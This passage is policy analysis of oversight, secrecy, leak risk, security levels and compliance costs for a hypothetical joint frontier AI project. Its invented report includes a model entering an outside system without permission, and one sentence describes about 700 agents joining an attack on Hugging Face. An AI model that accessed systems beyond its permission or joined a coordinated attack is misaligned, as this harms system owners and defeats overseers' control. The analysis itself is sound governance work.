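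The eight people who can receive the most restricted briefings would still come from both parties. GAO accepts requests from both committee chairs and senior minority members, so a party that loses a chamber can still get an investigation started. Oversight would lapse for long periods if it worked only when the President's opponents controlled Congress, so it is safer to give the minority a few rights of its own, such as reading the board's decisions and calling one witness at each hearing.

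### What the public can learn

The government can tell the public a lot about a secret project without revealing its methods. At a minimum, it can publish the project's purpose, spending, rules and audit conclusions, along with how many incidents have occurred and how many classified reports it has sent to overseers. The US government already publishes similar information about its intelligence work. It has released its total national intelligence budget every year since 2007, and it reports how many secret surveillance orders its courts approve without naming the targets.

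De Mooy proposes a similar minimum for government tests of private models. Officials would report each year how many models they reviewed, how long the reviews took and how each one ended. When a review led to a restriction, they would also have to tell the public promptly and give a reason. If officials failed to report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures could end the programme's authority unless Congress renewed it.

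### The test case of Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives the public much less than this. It deals with private models rather than a joint project, but the secrecy problem is the same. The head of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered". The process for testing hacking abilities is classified, and the threshold for coverage is also secret. Developers of covered models can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release them to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose.

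The order states its purpose but doesn't require agencies to publish their spending, audits, review counts or the rules of this voluntary framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported on 3 August that the framework was finished. An official said it wasn't classified, but that this didn't mean the government would "broadcast" it. Only participating companies would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

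The government has a good reason to keep the test secret. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) explains that an adversary who knew the test could work out which attacks the government can and can't detect. Companies also need assurance that officials will protect the models and trade secrets they hand over. But these reasons apply much less to the framework's procedures. A hacker would gain little from knowing when the 30 days start, how a company can appeal, or what a trusted partner must do to qualify.

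Hickok objects that the order provides for no unclassified summary to Congress and no role for GAO. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the power given to the head of the NSA, who helps set the standard and also decides whether a model meets it. It proposes that government-funded independent research centres check the standards and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. Officials would still make the final decision, but mistakes would be easier to notice.

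Some of the practical complaints come from industry. Roughly 100 organisations had early access to models in August, according to De Mooy, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. A security company left off the list may lose customers to one on it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported worries that companies not briefed would stay out because they knew too little about the reviews. People briefed on the framework told Axios that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". Conner adds that it is unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments, which would matter to any ally in a joint project.

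Critics often call the arrangement a licensing system, which is disputable because the order says it authorises no mandatory licensing. However, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models ten days after the President signed the order, and a company that remembers this may not feel entirely free to decline a voluntary review.

### The lawsuit and the bills

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework's text, terms, participants and legal authority, but not for the secret test or threshold. It argues that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen.

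The complaint cites the example of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the White House launched in July for agencies and companies to share information about software weaknesses. The administration said the effort depended on a law that protects companies from liability when they share such information. That law was due to expire on 30 September unless Congress extended it. The White House hadn't named any of the participating companies or published the terms, so Congress had to consider extending the protection without that information.

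On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The records include the seven-page review framework itself. The government cited exemptions for classified material, material protected by another law, and privileged internal documents.

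The claim that the framework contains classified material is hard to reconcile with what the official suggested in August, though it may be that only parts of the framework are classified. An agency can also classify a document after someone has requested it, if a senior official supervises the decision for each document. The court can check the claim by reading the framework in private. The exemption for internal documents may also be hard to defend, because it generally doesn't protect a policy that an agency has adopted and is applying, and officials had already gone through the framework with companies.

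Several bills would make parts of the system more open. De Mooy says that the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security tests for frontier systems, and that the AI Incident Reporting Act contains the duty to notify Congress described earlier. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight under civilian leadership. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) quotes one of the bill's sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, who argues that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

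All three were still proposals in August 2026. Any bill that hasn't become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The lawsuit may lead to the release of one framework's text sooner, but only a law could require the government to publish the next one.

### Tracing public money

Warso and Keseru (2026) found in *From Frameworks to Factories* that EU spending on AI is hard to trace. The EU has no consistent way of labelling it. In Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, AI is a theme that runs through many grants and has no budget line of its own. What the public can see also depends on whether the Commission manages the money itself, shares the task with member states or leaves it to a body such as the European Investment Bank Group.

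Official announcements often combine money already spent with commitments and political pledges. In February 2025 the European Commission's president announced that the EU aimed to mobilise €200 billion for AI. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of that, and the EU hoped to add €50 billion. Warso and Keseru say that the private initiative behind the pledge has provided little detail about how it will allocate or pay out the money. Without such detail, readers can't easily tell whether a commitment is new or was announced the year before.

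The study covers AI in general and leaves out national budgets, so spending on a project that combined EU and national money would probably be even harder to follow. The example project can avoid much of this trouble by putting one code on every payment, whichever partner makes it. It can also list promised, committed and paid amounts separately, and give computing time a money value at a published rate. Without that value, a government that contributed processors worth $500 million would appear to have given nothing.

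### The example project's public report

The report below fits on one page. Every figure is invented.

| Subject | What the project publishes for the year |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The project builds and tests general-purpose AI models for the lead government and its ally. It keeps the weights secret. |
| Spending | Partners paid $4 billion: $3.2 billion for computing, $450 million for staff, $200 million for security and $150 million for everything else. |
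| Rules | Anyone can read the master agreement, the board's voting rules and the classification guide, without their sensitive lines. |
| Board | The board considered 14 requests. It approved 11, delayed two and refused one. The head of government overrode no decision. |
| Audits | The spending auditor found no serious errors. The security auditor found nine weaknesses, and the project has repaired seven. The safety auditor found enough evidence for eight of the project's ten main safety claims. |
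| Incidents | The project recorded six incidents and 41 near misses. It found no theft of weights. One model entered an outside system without permission, and the project told the owner within 24 hours of discovering this. |
| Confidential reports | The project sent the government ten reports and one urgent message. |
| Secrecy | A reviewer checked 200 marked documents and found that 14 didn't need their marking. |
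| Dissent | Staff filed five formal dissents. Review panels agreed with two. |

The total of ten confidential reports includes quarterly, compute and capability reports. If the project published a separate count for each type, readers could work out from the three compute reports that its effective compute had grown about eightfold. The classification guide protects that information for six months. The legislature's committees would receive the separate counts, so they could check them against the reports in their files and ask about any that were missing.

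The number of recorded incidents could rise because the project had started searching its logs more carefully, even if it hadn't become more dangerous. The project should therefore keep the same definitions from year to year and publish how often it searches. It should also disclose any pause before the yearly report. If the board stops a training run for safety reasons, the project could announce this within seven days without naming the ability that caused the alarm.

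## Estimating and reducing the risk of leaks

The board, the auditors and the legislature's committees learn far more about the example project than its public report contains, and any of them could leak some of it. To estimate how much a rule adds to the risk, the project can estimate the risk with and without the rule, each time listing who would hold each kind of information, for how long, and how it could leak. The difference between the two estimates is more trustworthy than either estimate alone, because both rely on the same guesses.

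### How information gets out

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes 44 ways an outsider could obtain a developer's unpublished methods, from hacking and bribery to reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The RAND study drew on published cases and a May 2025 workshop with 20 specialists. The specialists worried most about people, including employees who say too much at a conference or over dinner. They thought even an amateur could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems or a talkative former employee. These are the opinions of a small group, and nobody has measured how often each route succeeds.

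Foreign intelligence services can combine several routes of attack and keep trying for years. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that Russian intelligence hackers had read its senior leaders' email, and the hackers later reached some of its source code. A theft of model weights might never become public, so the known cases probably understate the danger. CFG expected the planned European Frontier AI Initiative to be a valuable target for spies.

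Soviet intelligence penetrated the Manhattan Project mainly through people who worked on it. At least four Soviet sources worked at Los Alamos: Klaus Fuchs, the physicist Theodore Hall, the machinist David Greenglass and the engineer Oscar Seborer, whom historians identified publicly only in 2019. Carelessness was far more common than spying. From September 1943, the project's security officers investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leaked information. Assuming an average workforce of about 100,000 over the next two years, there was roughly one case a year for every 130 people.

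The best-documented recent theft of AI secrets was also committed by an insider. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. He had copied more than a thousand files about the company's AI supercomputers while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. He began copying in May 2022, and Google didn't find out until December 2023. Prosecutors also said that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was there when he was in China. Auditors who compare badge scans with computer logs, as the example project's would, should therefore consider that either record could be faked.

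Employees who move to a competitor can take knowledge without copying a file. An engineer who remembers which experiments failed can save a new employer months of work. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied secrets about its Grok model before accepting a job at OpenAI. It sued OpenAI the next month, but a judge dismissed the first version of that complaint in February 2026 because it didn't show that OpenAI itself had done anything wrong. Courts generally let people use their ordinary skill and experience in a new job, and these are hard to separate from an employer's secrets.

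When a developer shares a model with partners, they hold copies that the developer can't protect, and these can leak without a break-in at the developer. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and someone posted them online about a week later. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model that Mistral had shared for early testing.

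Companies also publish secrets by accident. In March 2026 Anthropic released an update to Claude Code, its programming tool, that included about half a million lines of the tool's source code. The company blamed human error. Deliberate publication can also reveal more than intended, as the two editions of the Smyth Report showed.

A rival can also imitate a model by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers, a method called distillation. This gives the rival some of the model's abilities but not its weights. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Outsiders can't easily check either company's claims.

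Anthropic's figures give an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which means many of the accounts may have looked like those of ordinary customers. Because the example project plans to let its ally use the models remotely, the project should look for similar questions across all accounts and also limit how many each account can ask.

### Leaks from overseers

Overseers have leaked secrets as well. In November 1949 Senator Edwin Johnson, a member of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, revealed on television that American scientists were working on a bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki. The government had been debating the hydrogen bomb in secret, and Johnson disclosed the programme's aim but no design.

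Allied officials can be spies too. Donald Maclean, a British diplomat and Soviet agent, became a secretary of the committee that managed atomic cooperation between the United States, Britain and Canada. His pass let him walk around the Atomic Energy Commission's headquarters without an escort.

Secrets can also leak through the documents that overseers request or write. In January 1953 the physicist John Wheeler lost a secret paper about the hydrogen bomb on an overnight train. The Joint Committee's staff were writing a history and had sent him the paper to check. Investigators never found it. In January 2024 hackers broke into an online system where American chemical plants had filed security plans and assessments of their own weaknesses. The agency running the system found no evidence that the hackers had taken the files, but warned the plants that it was possible.

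There is no good public count of how often overseers leak, partly because governments rarely identify who leaked to the press. The largest known American leaks of recent years, by Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira, came from military staff or contractors. That doesn't prove that overseers are more careful, because very few of the millions of Americans with clearances work for Congress. Executive branch staff and contractors would account for most leaks even if each overseer were just as likely to leak.

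The cases suggest that overseers and project staff leak different kinds of information. Johnson revealed a fact he had heard in a briefing, while Fuchs gave away details of the bomb's design because he had worked on it. Because people can leak only what they have, the project can reduce the harm from a careless or dishonest overseer by limiting what it gives her.

### A simple model

Suppose each person with access to a secret has the same chance, p, of leaking it in a year. One person keeps it for a year with probability 1 − p. If everyone behaves independently, n people all keep it for t years with probability (1 − p)^(nt). The chance of at least one leak is therefore

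P = 1 − (1 − p)^(nt)

In the example project, 60 people can reach the weights. With an illustrative p of 0.1 percent, the chance of a leak in one year is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰, or 5.8 percent. If 40 overseers had the same access, the chance would rise to 9.5 percent. Giving the overseers access to the research code, which 600 people can already reach, would raise the chance of a code leak from 45 to 47 percent.

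The idea comes from *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), in which Grimes examined how long a faked Moon landing could have stayed secret. He estimated p from three real secrets that insiders exposed: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study that left Black men with syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic tests at the FBI. He calculated that the 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 would almost certainly have exposed a hoax within four years.

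His values of p range from about four in a million for PRISM to about 245 in a million for the FBI tests. The table uses both values to show the example project's chance of at least one leak in a year. The numbers of holders are illustrative.

| Who has access | Holders | p = 0.1% (illustrative) | Grimes's highest p (0.0245%) | Grimes's lowest p (0.0004%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, staff only | 60 | 5.8% | 1.5% | 0.02% |
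| Weights, with 40 overseers | 100 | 9.5% | 2.4% | 0.04% |
| Research code, staff only | 600 | 45% | 14% | 0.25% |
| Research code, with 40 overseers | 640 | 47% | 15% | 0.26% |

With the lowest p, even the research code would probably stay secret for centuries, which is hard to believe given the cases above. Grimes deliberately chose numbers that favoured the conspirators. For PRISM, he counted all 30,000 agency employees, although far fewer would have known about the programme. If only 1,000 had known, his method would give a p about 30 times higher.

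Los Alamos offers another rough check. If it averaged 2,000 staff over two years, its four known spies equal 0.1 percent of staff per year. The illustrative value therefore seems plausible for a secret that a rival state badly wants, but it would be too low for careless talk, judging by the 1,500 wartime cases.

Grimes's own formula differs slightly from the one above: L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N)), where L is the chance of exposure and N is the number of people. For small groups the results are nearly the same. For the 600 people with code access and a p of 0.1 percent, his formula gives 36 percent instead of 45. It uses the chance of at least one leak in a year in place of the average number of leaks, so its first-year result can never exceed 63 percent, however many people know the secret, a limit the simpler formula doesn't have.

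The number of people with access often changes during the year. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed the formula for groups that grow or shrink, and his *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021) uses a version for growing groups. In the simple model, the project can replace nt with the total person-years of access. Forty overseers with access to the weights for three months add ten person-years, which raises the yearly chance of a leak from 5.8 to 6.8 percent. A six-person audit team that works for two weeks adds only about 0.02 percentage points.

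This works for weights, because a person who has lost access can no longer copy them, but not for methods, which people remember. If 90 of the 600 people with code access left each year and the project replaced them, 780 people would know at least some of its methods after two years. At the same p, the yearly chance of a leak would be 54 percent. The count of people who know a method should therefore include former staff until the method is no longer secret.

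### Where the calculation goes wrong

The formula covers only leaks by people who have access. A hacker who breaks into the right server can take the weights however few employees are allowed to use them. Suppose there is a separate 10 percent chance of that each year. With 60 people holding access, the total chance of losing the weights would be 15 percent a year. Halving the number of people with access would reduce the total to 13 percent, while halving the chance of a break-in would reduce it to 11 percent.

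Leaks also come in clusters. Greenglass became a spy through his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, and the same courier collected secrets from Greenglass and Fuchs. A shared grievance can also lead to several leaks, for example if managers ignore a safety warning that half the staff consider serious. Suppose that p, each person's yearly chance of leaking, is zero in nine years out of ten and 1 percent in the tenth, so that the average is still 0.1 percent. For the 600 people with code access, the average yearly chance of any leak would be about 10 percent instead of 45 percent, but the project should expect about six leaks in the bad year.

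AI agents fit the independence assumption even less well. A thousand copies of one model may respond the same way to the same temptation. About 700 of the 1,200 agents that were exchanging messages joined the attack on Hugging Face. The project should count a group of identical agents as one holder with an unknown and possibly high p, and limit what the whole group can access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that an internal coding assistant with broad access could show an engineer secrets from a part of the project she isn't cleared for.

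The value of p also depends on how the project treats its staff. Frederic Whitehurst, the scientist who exposed problems with the FBI's forensic tests, had written hundreds of letters to his superiors over about five years. Peter Buxtun had also complained internally about the Tuskegee study before he told a reporter. In both cases, the public learned of a serious wrong only because someone leaked it. If the example project's dissent panels work, a worried engineer has less reason to go to a newspaper, so taking the time to answer her may also protect the project's secrets.

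### What overseers need

Overseers can reduce leaks as well as cause them, because people behave more carefully when someone checks the access records. Suppose again that 40 overseers have access to the weights, and that they are as likely to leak as staff. To keep the overall risk from rising, their presence would have to cut each staff member's chance of leaking by two-thirds. For the research code, a 7 percent cut would be enough, because many more staff have access to it.

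That is a strong reason to keep most overseers away from the weights. A board member who must decide whether training can continue needs to know what the model did, how reliable the test was and what could go wrong. She wouldn't learn any of this from having a copy of the weights. Auditors sometimes need to use the weights, and a small team can do so in the guarded room described earlier. If six auditors had access all year, the chance of a leak would rise from 5.8 to 6.4 percent. The other 34 overseers could work from the auditors' findings.

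Findings can still cause harm if they leak, and reports are much easier to forward than model weights are to copy. The example project can keep the working details in the Secret annex and record who opens it. It can also set a deadline for recipients to return or destroy their copies, which would have meant that Wheeler had less material to lose.

Even if all 40 overseers held the weights, the risk of a leak would rise by less than four percentage points a year. A project might reasonably accept that if it had no other way to discover that a model was unsafe, but in most cases it has another way.

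### Security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) describes five kinds of attacker and sets out roughly what a developer would need to stop each one. Governments and developers can use the corresponding security levels as a common vocabulary for specifying which kind of attacker they mean, but the levels don't certify a company.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Approximate effort behind one attack |
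|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group, or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but already has access |
| 4 | A leading intelligence service on an ordinary operation | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million |
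| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The most capable states can each run more than 100 operations of the fourth kind a year, so a frontier project should expect to be the target of at least one. Operations of the fifth kind are rare because they cost so much, but the example project spends $4 billion a year, so a state that could steal the result for $1 billion would save a lot of money.

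Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the levels to algorithmic secrets in July 2026. Weights can be kept on a few guarded servers, but methods are spread across code, messages and people's memories. A company might therefore reach level 4 for its weights but only level 2 for its methods. The researchers think most frontier developers could reach the first two levels quickly and start work on the third now. Protecting methods at levels 4 and 5 could require isolated buildings, government vetting and limits on where researchers travel, and some of these measures might be impossible without government help.

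Level 5 security for weights would also take years to prepare, since much of it depends on the design of the building and the choice of hardware. The SL5 Task Force has more than 50 participants from AI companies, data centres, chipmakers and the national security field, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The task force's first draft standard focuses on the measures that take longest to prepare, so that developers could still reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national programme to reach that level.

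The US government has started developing its own standards. In July 2026, NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) compared AI data centres with older supercomputers and made basic security recommendations. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, links the draft to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The agenda for a July workshop held by NIST (2026) lists talks on a RAND standard for level 3, the task force's plan for level 5, and a separate CAISI framework. Developers may soon have several standards to choose from, and the example project should pick one before its partners start buying equipment.

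The example project could reasonably aim to protect its weights at level 4 now, design new buildings for level 5, and protect most research code at level 3. Even this would be a large step for its companies if they resemble OpenAI and Anthropic, which were reportedly at or just below level 3.

Some theories of deterrence require security to be limited. Barnett and Scher discuss a world in which states hold back because their rivals could sabotage a dangerous project. Security would have to stop terrorists and criminals but still let rival states see one another's progress. Barnett and Scher doubt that this would be stable. A project that wants to reassure rivals would do better to send them selected risk assessments, as Belfield suggests, because a spy who can see a model's test results may also be able to steal the model.

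### Who should enforce security

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) set out four options in another RAND paper, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*. They studied security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed 17 people from government, AI companies and cybersecurity.

Under the strictest option, Congress would make security standards compulsory for developers of high-risk models. Those whose models used more than 10²⁶ calculations in training would have to defend against foreign states, undergo regular audits and let government specialists try to break in. A regulator could fine them or halt their training. A milder option would require developers to obtain security approval only if they want to sell to federal agencies. Under a third option, an industry body would certify companies that chose to join. The last option would leave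 security to the developers, while the government offered them threat intelligence, staff vetting and help with testing.

The researchers expect compulsory standards to produce the strongest security and voluntary cooperation the weakest. They don't recommend one option for every case because the choice depends on how dangerous one thinks frontier models will become. Their ratings are judgements, but they have fairly strong evidence against relying on companies' assessments of themselves. When the US health department began checking organisations that had previously assessed themselves, it found that many lacked basic protections for patients' records. A 2019 audit of defence contractors found similar gaps, and some contractors hadn't set up multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

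Even before Congress acts, the example project's master agreement can require the companies to accept inspections and attempted break-ins, and the government can withhold a quarterly payment if they refuse. But the agreement doesn't cover models the companies build outside the project, even if the same engineers use the same methods, so covering those would require a general law.

Two of the partners are national laboratories, so the government would also be inspecting itself. The second government body should therefore commission the security tests and have the power to suspend access at a laboratory as well as at a company.

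### What compartments and delays hide

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call compartments the central principle for protecting algorithmic secrets. In the example project, barriers between the companies leave 200 people in each company's compartment. If p is again 0.1 percent, the chance that a given company's code leaks in a year is 18 percent. The chance of a leak somewhere in the project is still 45 percent, but a leak now exposes one company's code instead of all three companies' code, so the expected loss falls from 45 to 18 percent of the code.

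Overseers can miss a problem that spans several compartments. Suppose three companies' models can each do a different part of a cyberattack, and the project plans to combine them. An auditor cleared for only one company would find nothing alarming. Project leaders could also use a compartment to keep unwelcome results from the board, and truthfully say they had followed the need-to-know rule.

The US Navy's A-12, a stealth aircraft developed under special access rules, shows how long problems can stay hidden. In April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the programme was in good shape. In June the contractors told the Navy that they would miss the schedule and exceed the agreed price, and Cheney cancelled the aircraft the following January. Secrecy was probably only part of the reason, since managers had also played down bad news they knew, but it limited how many people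 could challenge them.

The example project can give a few people access to every compartment. Six auditors with access to all three companies' code would add a 0.6 percent yearly chance of all of it leaking, which is small compared with the 18 percent chance for each company. The auditors should be able to choose which files to open, because a manager who selects the files can hide a problem without breaking any rule. The board and the second government body should also have a complete list of compartments, with the purpose and size of each, so that people outside the project know what to ask for even if they can't see inside.

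Delaying a report protects information for a while without hiding it permanently. A public account of a security weakness does much less harm once the project has fixed the weakness. But delaying reports to people who could stop the work can be dangerous. The example project's effective compute doubles about every 110 days, so a legislative committee that received a capability report 90 days late would have only about 20 days left before the next doubling.

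The example project can set a different delay for each audience. The board and the second government body should get the conclusions at once and the details through the auditors. A committee can get the conclusions within days if its cleared advisers handle them, while the public waits until 90 days after the repair. If the repair takes a long time, someone outside the project should have to approve each further delay, so that managers can't use an unrepaired weakness as a reason to stay silent indefinitely.

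## Estimating and reducing the compliance burden

Clearances, compartments and approvals protect the example project's secrets, but they take up time that its staff could spend building and testing models. Reports, audits and board votes also take up staff time. People who must follow a rule tend to exaggerate its burden, and the officials who wrote it tend to understate that burden, so both sides need a calculation they can check.

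### The standard cost method

The Dutch government popularised a simple method in the early 2000s, when it set out to cut businesses' paperwork by a quarter. Analysts split a rule into tasks and work out the cost of each one:

yearly cost = hours per task × hourly cost × times a year × number of parties

The example project must submit about seven routine reports a year. If each takes 1,500 hours of testing, writing and review, at $150 an hour, the reports cost about $1.6 million a year. The hourly rate matches the project's invented accounts, in which 1,500 people each work 2,000 hours a year at a total cost of $450 million. The estimate counts the partners as one party because they report together. If the three companies and two laboratories each wrote its own full version of each report, the annual cost would be about $7.9 million.

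The method counts only the work a rule adds. A careful developer would test a new model anyway, so if testing takes 1,000 of the 1,500 hours, the reporting rule costs about $0.5 million. Two audits that each take 10,000 hours of staff time cost another $3 million, plus the auditors' fees.

The formula estimates the cost of paperwork well but leaves out the cost of delay. Suppose the project hires 300 people a year, and each waits 200 days for a clearance and loses 60 percent of her output while waiting. If a year of her work is worth $500,000, the loss is 300 × 200/365 × 0.6 × $500,000, or about $49 million. That is more than ten times the cost of the reports and the staff time for audits.

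Many qualified people have given up on government jobs to avoid the vetting, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) by the Performance Accountability Council, which leads the reform of US vetting. The council gives no number. If 30 of the 300 recruits withdrew and their posts stayed empty for four more months, the example project would lose another $5 million of work. The real loss could be greater, because the best candidates have the most other offers and would probably leave first.

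A partner may also decline to join. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, saying that it created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the AI Act. If one of the example project's companies withdrew, the project would lose that company's engineers, and the overseers would no longer see its models. Mitch and colleagues expect a similar problem with security rules that apply only to developers who want federal business. If the rules are too strict, developers may stay out, and the rules would not protect their models.

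### The cost of security rules

The most detailed US estimate is for the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which requires defence contractors to prove that they protect government information. The Department of Defense (2024) brought the programme's main rule into effect in December 2024. According to GAO, the department forecast that the rule would cost $4.0 billion or $4.2 billion a year, depending on the discount rate.

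The forecast leaves out much of the cost of the protections. CMMC has three levels, and the department assumed that contractors had already paid for the protections at the first two because earlier rules required them by the end of 2017, as DefenseScoop reported. The 2019 audit mentioned earlier found that some contractors hadn't complied, so their actual costs are higher than forecast. The department included the cost of the third-level protections, which were new. In its 2023 proposal, it estimated that a larger company would pay $21.1 million to install them and $4.1 million a year to run them.

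The third level is the closest match for the example project. About 3,380 companies will need it, compared with 118,290 that will need an outside assessment at the second level, according to JD Supra's *Ready or Not, CMMC Is Here*. If the project's three companies had none of the protections, they would pay about $63 million once and $12 million a year, but they probably have some already. However, the third level covers unclassified information, and protecting model weights from a foreign intelligence service would cost more.

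The US government spent $18.39 billion on classification in fiscal 2017, according to the National Archives' *Information Security Oversight Office Releases FY 2017 Report to the President* (2018). FCW's *Why it's time for a major tech overhaul of the classification system* (2018) reported that contractors spent another $1.5 billion and that the government's own spending had almost doubled since 2009. Little of this money goes to deciding what is secret. The total also covers clearances, guarded buildings and secure computers, as the Federation of American Scientists explained when discussing the 2005 figures.

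About 4 million people held clearances in 2017, so the average cost was roughly $5,000 per person. At that rate, the example project would pay $7.5 million a year for its 1,500 staff, far less than the $200 million it spends on security. The average is a poor guide to the cost of a project that foreign spies are eager to steal from, because it includes many people who rarely handle classified material.

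The official total may not be reliable either, because agencies supplied the data themselves. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) omitted the total from the next year's report, as Unredacted's *ISOO's FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019) pointed out. In ISOO's *2018 Report to the President*, the director explained that his staff had analysed the agencies' data and decided they needed new ways to collect uniform and accurate figures.

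### How long clearances take

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency conducts most US background investigations. In September 2026 ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site, reported that the agency's latest averages for contractors' staff were 197 days for a first Secret clearance and 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance. Investigators took 59 of the 197 days, and the officials who then decide whether to grant the clearance took 117.

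Those officials became the bottleneck partly because investigators had sped up. The fastest 90 percent of Top Secret investigations took 32 percent less time in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR* (2026). Investigators passed on so many finished cases that the backlog reached about 12,000 by March 2026, as ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) record. A project that measured only the investigations would have expected recruits to arrive sooner than they did. GAO found that agencies had missed their targets for nearly every stage.

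Other published averages are lower because they cover different people. The government-wide figure includes a very large number of military recruits, according to ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026). Until 2026, the usual figures also left out the slowest tenth of cases. On that older measure, employees of Energy Department contractors waited 82 to 98 days for a Secret clearance in fiscal 2024, ClearanceJobs reported. The example project's two laboratories might therefore get people cleared sooner than its companies, but some recruits will still fall into the slowest tenth.

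Getting secure facilities approved can take longer than getting staff cleared. Contractors told the government in March 2026 that they were waiting 12 to 18 months for facility approval, which they blamed on a backlog at a single approving organisation. At the example project's pace, the effective compute of its largest training run would grow 10-fold to 32-fold while a new partner waited for approval.

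### Researchers' paperwork and AI laws

The Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of US universities and federal agencies, has surveyed thousands of scientists who hold federal grants. They estimated that administration took up 42 percent of their federally funded research time in the 2012 survey and 44 percent in the 2018 survey. Scientists annoyed by paperwork may have been more likely to answer, and the estimates include time spent applying for grants, which the example project's staff don't have to do.

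The surveys still suggest that a count of large tasks misses many small ones. The example project's reports and audits take 30,500 hours a year, only 1 percent of its staff's time. Approvals, training, time sheets and access requests could easily take more. If they took 5 percent of staff time, they would cost $22.5 million, several times as much as the reports and audits.

European experience shows that an agency can cut such work. In 2018 the European Court of Auditors examined Horizon 2020, then the EU's main research programme, and surveyed its grant recipients. It found that most of the programme's simplifications had made their lives easier. The time from application deadline to signed grant had fallen by more than a third, to a little over six months, but frequent changes to the guidance had confused applicants. The findings apply fairly directly to a consortium such as EUROPA, whose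 members answer to an EU body, but they don't cover secrecy or model testing.

Estimates of the cost of complying with AI laws vary widely. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that its proposed AI Act would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus up to €7,500 for checking that the system complied. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, calculated that the act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers who worked on the study used for both estimates replied that the think tank had applied the costs for high-risk systems far too broadly. Neither estimate is much help for frontier AI development, since both mainly concern products such as recruitment software.

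The closest comparison is a 2024 proposal by the US Commerce Department to require quarterly reports from developers of very large models. The department estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total for no more than 15 companies. That is about 333 hours per company, or 83 hours per report, if all 15 had to report. The estimate covered answering the government's questions but not running new tests, and nobody could check it because the rule never took effect.

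### Recalculating the example budget

The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others at their original values. The changes to the audit fee, waiting times and hours per report use the published figures above, including Brundage and colleagues' estimate of $1 million or more for a moderate-assurance audit. The other changes are illustrative.

| Assumption | Original | New value | Item's yearly cost, before and after |
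|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per report | 1,500 | 83 | $1.6 million; $0.09 million |
| Fee for each of two audits | Not included | $1 million | $3 million; $5 million |
| Wait for a Secret clearance | 200 days | 197 days | $49 million; $49 million |
| Wait for a Top Secret clearance | 200 days | 243 days | $49 million; $60 million |
| Wait at an Energy Department laboratory | 200 days | 90 days | $49 million; $22 million |
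| Output lost while waiting | 60 percent | 30 percent | $49 million; $25 million |
| Value of a year's work | $500,000 | $300,000 | $49 million; $30 million |
| Recruits who need a clearance | 300 | 15 | $49 million; $2.5 million |

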